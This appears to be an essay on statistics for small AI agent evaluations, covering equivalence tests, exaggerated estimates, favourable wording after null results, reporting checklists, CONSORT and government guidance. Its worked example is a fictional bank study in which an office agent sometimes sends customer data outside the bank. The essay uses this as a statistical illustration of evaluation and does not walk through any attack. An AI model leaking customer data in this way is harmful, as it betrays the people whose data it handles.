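An equivalence test helps prevent readers from taking a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. On the second benchmark, the arm with the floor did not differ significantly from even sharing (p = 0.219), but Ge could not establish equivalence because the estimate of +0.026 lies outside the margin. An estimate can also pass an equivalence test and differ significantly from zero. Across 20 seeds, the gentler routing rule scored 0.012 below even sharing. The 90 per cent interval, about −0.019 to −0.004, lies within the margin and excludes zero, which suggests a real but small loss. Ge treats this pooled estimate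 as descriptive because the decision to add seeds came after the first eight results.

The margin is too wide to show that the floor removed most of the harm in the first benchmark. The harm was only 0.027, and the interval for the arm with the floor extends to −0.016, so more than half of the harm could remain. Ge calculates that the floor removed 80 per cent of it, but acknowledges that this figure is unreliable because the estimate of the harm is itself uncertain.

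The equivalence test cannot replace a direct comparison either. Without the floor, the differences varied so much between seeds that the arm would have failed the test even if the average difference had been exactly zero. Contrasting "equivalent with the floor" with "not equivalent without it" therefore repeats the mistake of comparing a significant result with a non-significant one.

### Exaggerated estimates and wrong signs

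Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. For any study with noisy data, Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend estimating the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign (a *Type S* error) and the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the effect (a *Type M* error, or exaggeration ratio).

Suppose a safeguard raises an agent's average score by 5 points, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. With eight runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/8), or 10 points. An estimate is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least 19.6 points in either direction, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 3.9 times the true gain. These figures assume that the standard error is known and the estimates are normally distributed.

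| True gain | Chance of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 9% | 4.8 times |
| 10 points | 17% | 1% | 2.5 times |
| 20 points | 52% | almost none | 1.4 times |
| 28 points | 80% | almost none | 1.1 times |

In one of Gelman and Carlin's examples, a published study found a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). Election research suggested that a true difference of 2 points was at the upper end of what was plausible. With the study's standard error of 8.1 points, an effect of that size would produce a significant result 6 per cent of the time. Of those significant results, 24 per cent would have the wrong sign, and on average they would overstate the size of the effect by a factor of 9.7.

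These calculations depend on the assumed true effect, which must come from outside the study. An analyst who uses the observed 17 points instead would conclude that the study had been reasonably powerful. A new agent behaviour may have little earlier evidence behind it, in which case Gelman and Carlin advise trying a wide range of effects.

Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that the two quantities don't help researchers design or interpret studies. They prefer to test against a minimum effect and to report either a *critical effect size*, the smallest estimate that could have been significant, or an estimate corrected for selection. *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (Lakens, 2025) includes a reply by Gelman, who defends wide use of the two quantities and explains that they are mainly for understanding selection on significance. In the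 example above, the critical effect size of 19.6 points provides much the same warning as the table without requiring a guess about the true effect, but it does not show how often the estimate would have the wrong sign.

Exaggeration comes from selection, so it matters less for the loss of 0.027 in Ge's first benchmark, which Ge had predicted and reported even though it was not significant. It matters more for the advantage of 0.047 on unseen functions, which nobody had predicted. That was the only comparison, among about seventy uncorrected tests, in which a routing rule did significantly better than even sharing. Ge treats it as awaiting replication.

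*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a small pilot of language-model safety tests in which only one effect stood out. After partial pooling with the other estimates, that effect moved much of the way towards the group average, and its interval included zero.

### Favourable wording after a null result

The wording of a paper can also make a weak primary result look stronger. *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 randomized medical trials and found "spin" in the conclusions of 58 per cent of the abstracts. Examples include emphasising a significant secondary outcome or subgroup, and presenting a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments are equally effective.

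Explaining a mechanism, as in "the floor works by preventing missed rounds", assumes that there was a loss to prevent, and readers may not go back to check. Ge is mostly careful about this and states, even in the introduction, that the loss in the first benchmark was not significant with six seeds. But Ge also writes that the floor "removes the detected harm in both regimes", although the six-seed experiment on the first benchmark had not detected harm at the 5 per cent level. A more accurate description would be: "Without the floor, the success rate was 0.027 lower than with even sharing (p = 0.062). With the floor, it was 0.006 lower than with even sharing. We did not directly test the difference between the arms with and without the floor."

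### When evidence for a mechanism can stand

A claim about a mechanism can be justified even when the primary result is not significant, because an experiment that removes a suspected cause has its own comparison. If a floor reliably raises the success rate of a routing rule, that finding holds even when the rule's loss against a third arm is uncertain. Such an experiment is also much stronger evidence than a pattern an analyst notices in the logs of a disappointing trial.

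This reply is convincing only if the evaluator planned the intervention, gave it its own control, compared the two directly and repeated the result. Ge's experiments meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction recorded before the runs | Met | Met |
| Control that differs only in the suspected cause | Partly met | Partly met |
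| Direct comparison of intervention and control | Not reported | Met |
| Result repeated | Partly met, by the second benchmark | Partly met, by the first benchmark |

Ge recorded the predictions in dated entries in the project's code repository. Ge predicted that the success rate with the floor would be within 0.015 of the rate with even sharing on the first benchmark, and that the floor would remove at least half of the loss on the second. Both predictions were correct, but the first was a weak test because an arm could meet it without any help from the floor if the routing rule did little harm on its own.

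The control is only partly adequate because the floor changes both the number of missed rounds and the maximum number of pairs a stage can receive. With six pairs and four stages, that maximum is three with the floor and six without it. Ge acknowledges this and ran a further experiment on the first benchmark's tasks. The stage that most needed improvement received all four pairs in every fourth round and none in between, so its total was the same as under even sharing. The success rate fell by 0.075 (p = 0.031). The loss disappeared when Ge made that stage's adjustments four times as large in the rounds when it received pairs, although the stage still missed three rounds in four.

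Missed rounds therefore seem to matter because the stage's numbers change too little in total over training, and they are not harmful in themselves. Ge presents this as a candidate explanation because no control ruled out that the larger adjustments helped for another reason. The evidence that the floor helps is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

The replication is also limited. Both floor experiments used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Ge did not test the floor on the other two models. The tasks in the second benchmark have no natural final answer, so Ge's software prompts the agent to reply "CORRECT" after every successful tool call, and the last stage only has to learn to repeat that word. On unseen functions, agents trained with the concentrated rule gave this reply after 90 per cent of successful calls, compared with 100 per cent for even sharing, but their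 tool arguments were slightly more accurate (73 against 70 per cent, p = 0.062). The large improvement on the second benchmark therefore supports the claim that neglecting a stage prevents it from learning, but it is weak evidence of how well agents call functions.

The data support the claim that, for this model, giving every stage a floor of one pair per round prevented a large loss on the second benchmark. On the first, they show only that the loss in these runs was smaller with the floor than without it. If the true improvement there is 0.022, as observed, a direct paired test would need roughly 16 to 23 seeds for 80 per cent power, and about four times as many if the improvement is half as large. Ge's entire study, including pilots and failed runs, took about 280 hours on a single laptop graphics processor, so a larger test of this one comparison should be feasible.

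## Writing the report: an example with eight runs per arm

A fictional bank wants to know whether a safety reminder keeps an office agent from sending customer data outside the bank. It runs the agent on one task, eight times with the reminder and eight times without, for 40 turns per run. The primary endpoint is a confirmed breach, recorded when two reviewers who do not know the run's arm read the log and agree that customer data left the bank. A monitoring program also flags every turn in which the agent opens a customer record the task does not require.

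| Arm | Flagged turns in each run | Flagged turns in total | Runs with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 12 of 320 | 1 of 8 |
| Plain | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 30 | 40 of 320 | 3 of 8 |

### One run with 30 flags

An analyst who pools the turns compares 12 of 320 with 40 of 320. A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.00005.

A permutation test on the run totals gives p = 0.60. The arms differ by 28 flags, and one run has 30 of the 52 flags. A gap at least this large occurs only when the group containing that run has at least 40 flags, so its other seven runs must have at least ten of the remaining 22. That is true for 3,830 of the 6,435 ways to choose those seven runs, or 60 per cent.

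Without the run with 30 flags, the plain arm would average 1.4 flags per run, slightly fewer than the 1.5 in the reminder arm. The bank should still keep that run in the analysis and describe what happened in it. A rare run in which the agent opens dozens of records may be what the bank worries about, but one example does not show that the reminder prevents such runs.

### A misleading paragraph and a corrected one

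The bank's analyst might write:

> The reminder reduced breaches from 38 to 13 per cent, but the difference was not significant because the study was underpowered (observed power 6 per cent). The reminder significantly reduced risky behaviour, from 12.5 to 3.8 per cent of turns (p < 0.001). Agents with the reminder also asked for permission more often (p = 0.04), which shows that it works by making them more cautious.

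Every number in this paragraph is correct. A better version would be:

> We started 17 runs of one task and analysed 16, eight with the reminder and eight without it. A server failure stopped one run without the reminder at turn 3, and we replaced it under a rule set in advance. The agent committed a breach in 1 of 8 runs with the reminder and 3 of 8 without it, a difference of 25 percentage points in favour of the reminder (95 per cent Newcombe interval −17 to 59; Fisher's exact test, p = 0.57). With eight runs per arm, we would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a reminder that prevented every breach only if about 70 per cent of runs without it contained a breach. The monitor flagged 12 turns with the reminder and 40 without it, but 30 of the 40 were in one run (permutation test on run totals, p = 0.60). The agent asked for permission in 7 of 8 runs with the reminder and 2 of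 8 without it, a difference of 63 points (unadjusted 95 per cent interval 14 to 83). This is one of nine secondary comparisons, all listed in the appendix. We chose seven of them, including this one, after reading the logs. We did not test whether asking for permission prevents breaches.

The corrected paragraph begins with the runs because readers need to know how many there were and whether any are missing. Replacing a run matters little if the bank did so because a server failed, under a rule set beforehand, but if the bank had replaced a run after seeing a breach in it, the comparison would be invalid.

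"Reduced breaches from 38 to 13 per cent" implies that the reminder caused the difference and hides how few breaches there were. If one of the plain arm's three breaches had occurred in the reminder arm instead, each arm would have had two. The interval includes both a moderate harm and a very large benefit, so the corrected version describes the difference without claiming that the reminder caused it.

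The explanation "because the study was underpowered" assumes that the reminder works and that the bank failed to show it only because the sample was too small. The corrected version gives the minimum detectable effect instead. With no breaches in the reminder arm, Fisher's test is significant only if at least five of the eight plain runs contain one. The chance of that is 80 per cent if the true breach rate in the plain arm is about 70 per cent, but only 36 per cent if it is 50 per cent.

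The sentence about risky behaviour changes the unit of analysis from runs to turns without making the change clear. It also labels the flagged turns "risky", although one of the plain arm's breaches might have occurred in a run with a single flag, and the runs with three flags might have been harmless. The corrected version gives the totals, shows where they came from and uses a test on whole runs.

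The p-value of 0.04 for permission requests comes from one of nine comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would raise it to 0.37. The observed difference is still large enough to be worth testing in a new study.

To claim that the reminder "works by making them more cautious", the bank would need good evidence that the reminder prevents breaches and an experiment on caution, and it has neither. The bank could, for example, add an arm that has the reminder but no way to ask for permission, and compare breaches in that arm directly with those in the reminder arm.

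### Why observed power adds nothing

*Observed power* is power calculated as if the true effect were equal to the observed one. For observed breach rates of 12.5 and 37.5 per cent with eight runs per arm, Fisher's test has an observed power of 6 per cent. For a given test and sample size, observed power gives mostly the same information as the p-value, so it adds little about the design.

The connection is exact for a test based on the normal distribution. If the estimate is *z* standard errors from zero, a new study with that true effect would produce a significant result with probability

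Φ(*z* − 1.96) + Φ(−*z* − 1.96),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The p-value depends on *z* alone, so each p-value has one observed power:

| P-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.57 | 9% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 73% |

A non-significant result therefore always has an observed power below about 50 per cent, however large the study. Suppose the bank had made 10,000 runs per arm and found breaches in 24.5 per cent of runs with the reminder and 25.0 per cent without it. The p-value would be 0.41 and the observed power only 13 per cent. But the interval for the difference, −0.7 to 1.7 percentage points, would rule out any sizeable effect, so an analyst would be wrong to blame the result on low power.

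A power calculation is informative when the assumed effect size comes from outside the data, like the odds ratios of 2 and 3 that Hong and colleagues used for their laboratory trial. The bank should plan its next study around the smallest benefit that would justify using the reminder. If that benefit is a fall in breaches from 40 to 20 per cent of runs, the study needs about 82 runs per arm.

### A reporting list

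A report on a comparison with few runs should contain these items, in this order:

1. The unit of analysis and the number of independent runs in each arm, with anything the runs share, such as a task or a message board.
2. The number of runs started, excluded and replaced in each arm, with the reasons, and whether the rule for excluding them existed before the results.
3. The primary endpoint as counts in each arm, with the difference, its 95 per cent interval and the name of the method.
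4. The minimum detectable effect and the assumed rate behind it.
5. The value for every run, in a table if there are few runs and in a data file if there are many.
6. The number of secondary comparisons, which of them were planned, and whether the intervals and p-values are adjusted.
7. A claim about a mechanism only if a planned experiment changed the suspected cause and compared the arms directly. Otherwise, the report describes the pattern and names the experiment that would test the explanation.

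For the bank, items 1 to 5 would fit in one paragraph and a table with 16 numbers. With those numbers, a reader could repeat every test on the flagged turns and notice the run with 30 flags.

### Two papers that disclose unadjusted intervals

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents in senior roles, such as a judge or a committee chair, handle other people's evidence responsibly. Eight models completed 12,392 episodes based on 477 cases. In one part of the study, the agents followed a majority of vague reviews in 457 of 944 decisions (48 per cent) on 118 research papers. The published interval, 43 to 54 per cent, comes from resampling whole papers. Treating all 944 decisions as independent would have narrowed it to about 45 to 52 per cent.

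In an appendix, Xie and colleagues write that their intervals are "not multiplicity-adjusted" and that comparisons for individual models are descriptive. They also say they draw no conclusions from tests on pooled episodes, because these tests treat repeated uses of the same paper as independent. Another evaluator could copy this clear wording almost unchanged.

Only the appendix discloses that the intervals are unadjusted, and this would be more useful next to the results. The main text lists four models for which a prompt about the role's duties significantly reduced one kind of failure, judging by whether the interval excludes zero. The prompt's effects on three measures in eight models give 24 intervals, of which 17 exclude zero, all in the direction of better behaviour. If the prompt had no effect, we would expect about one interval to exclude zero. The general finding that the prompt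 improves behaviour is therefore well supported, but a single result, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reduction of 9 percentage points (interval 1 to 18), might not remain significant after correction.

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had agents choose between two interventions in a simulated market crash. In one condition, the agents could first run experiments on a copy of the market. The paper calls its intervals "nominal" and states that it makes "no pooled or multiplicity-adjusted claim". It also separates the primary comparison from the secondary comparisons and from those chosen after seeing the results.

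Lu and colleagues' account of missing data is a good model for item 2 of the list. They scored 362 of 576 planned decisions. The agent returned no decision in 123 cases, and an infrastructure failure blocked the other 91. Only one of the three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, completed every decision. The other two had 20 and 16 of the 48 pairs needed for their primary comparison, and Lu and colleagues leave those comparisons unresolved instead of analysing only the completed pairs. That is sensible, because the decisions an agent fails to make may be the difficult ones.

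For Luna, access to experiments reduced the average loss from poor choices by 5.1 units, with an interval of 1.0 to 9.5. The interval excludes zero, but a two-sided sign-flip test on the 24 simulated markets gives a p-value of 0.075. Lu and colleagues call the two-sided evidence borderline and explain that bootstrap intervals can be too narrow with so few markets. The abstract reports only the interval, so someone who reads no further will think the evidence is stronger than it is. Each of the three models had its own primary comparison, which gave the study three chances of a positive result, although two of the comparisons remained unresolved.

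Lu and colleagues included a placebo condition in which the agents could use the same tools, but every experiment returned the same results from an unrelated market. Luna did 2.7 units better with real experiments than with the placebo, but the interval runs from 1.0 units worse to 6.3 units better. They therefore claim a benefit from access to the laboratory as a whole and leave open how much of it comes from the experimental evidence.

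### CONSORT and its cluster-trial extension

Medical researchers have used such lists for longer. CONSORT is a guideline for reporting randomised trials. Its current version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items.

CONSORT (2025) requires a report to state the measured variable, analysis metric, method of aggregation and time point for every primary and secondary outcome. The bank would have to write something like "confirmed breach, present or absent, as a proportion of runs, within 40 turns". If the analyst had also done this for the flagged turns, they would have had to choose between run totals and pooled turns before seeing the run with 30 flags. CONSORT also requires a report to state all the assumptions behind the sample size, which correspond to the minimum detectable effect in item 4.

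The CONSORT flow diagram shows how many participants were lost or excluded at each stage from enrolment to analysis, and why. With few changes, it would work for agent runs. An evaluator would show how many runs started, how many received the intended prompt and tools, how many stopped early and how many entered the primary analysis. In AISI's cyber evaluation, where some runs had a faulty prompt, a diagram for each model would have shown how many of its runs received the intended one.

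For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT recommends reporting both relative and absolute effects. The bank would therefore add that the breach rate with the reminder was 0.33 times the rate without it, with an approximate interval of 0.04 to 2.6. CONSORT also calls for separating planned from unplanned analyses and, where relevant, discussing the number of analyses among the limitations. Neither CONSORT nor the list above requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

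A separate extension covers cluster trials, which assign whole groups, such as schools or hospital wards, to a treatment. Turns are grouped within runs just as patients are grouped within wards. If the bank analyses turns, it should report the number of runs, the turns per run, the intraclass correlation and how it allowed for that correlation in the analysis. If it analyses only run totals, reporting the intraclass correlation is optional but would help someone plan a longer or shorter evaluation.

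Researchers do not always follow the extension. *Bayesian statistics in the design and analysis of cluster randomised controlled trials* reviewed the main results papers of seven trials. Six papers made clear how the analysis allowed for clustering, but none reported an estimated intraclass correlation, and none clearly allowed for clustering in the sample size. Seven trials are too few to judge the field, but they suggest that a checklist alone does not guarantee complete reports.

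*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) is another extension, for trials in which each group receives both treatments at different times. An evaluation that switches a reminder on and off within each run has a similar design.

### Official guidance for AI evaluations

Government bodies have started to publish guidance on AI evaluations, but it only partly covers studies like the bank's. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance tells evaluators to report uncertainty, run several trials per test item, use power analysis where possible and keep full logs. It also calls preregistration best practice.

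The document covers automated tests of language models. It excludes agentic evaluations, evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. The bank's study is an evaluation of both excluded kinds, and much of the reporting list concerns interpretation. The network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but it gives no advice on reporting many comparisons.

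The network also recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one part of the test items and calculate the final result on another part that they have not looked at. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20 to 30 per cent of the items for the final result. With 100 items, that leaves at most 30, and a score of 50 per cent would have an interval of about 33 to 67 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 if all 100 were used. An evaluator with few items should therefore check the width of the interval before choosing the split.

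Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example gives an interval of 74 to 89 per cent for 83 correct answers out of 100, which matches the Wilson method. The department also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which reports should include regardless of the number of runs.

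The post's advice on comparing models is weaker. It suggests that overlapping intervals may mean there is no statistical reason to prefer either model. That is true of its example, 83 against 87 correct answers, but intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Two 95 per cent intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, as *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out. The bank should report an interval for the difference, as item 3 requires.

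The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced its draft guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026). The draft's voluntary practices cover automated benchmarks for language models and agent systems. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft separates variation between repeated answers from variation between test items, and suggests publishing item-level results as well as averages.

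The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further and ask for the variance between runs of each task. They argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, not a setting evaluators can lower to cut costs, and they warn against presenting a single run as proof that a capability is reliable. Their own research used five runs per task, which can show inconsistency across a benchmark with many tasks. On one task, however, five runs per arm would give the bank even less information than it has now.

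A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, recommends mixed models for benchmark results. In NIST's tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed models estimated uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a statistical model. Mixed models suit large sets of questions better than 16 runs of one task, for which a table of run totals and a permutation test are easier to check.

The UK AI Security Institute writes that best practice for evaluating AI systems such as agents, as opposed to models, is not yet settled. An evaluator with eight runs per arm can follow the AI guidance on uncertainty and logs, but CONSORT has more precise rules for missing runs, the definition of outcomes and unplanned analyses.
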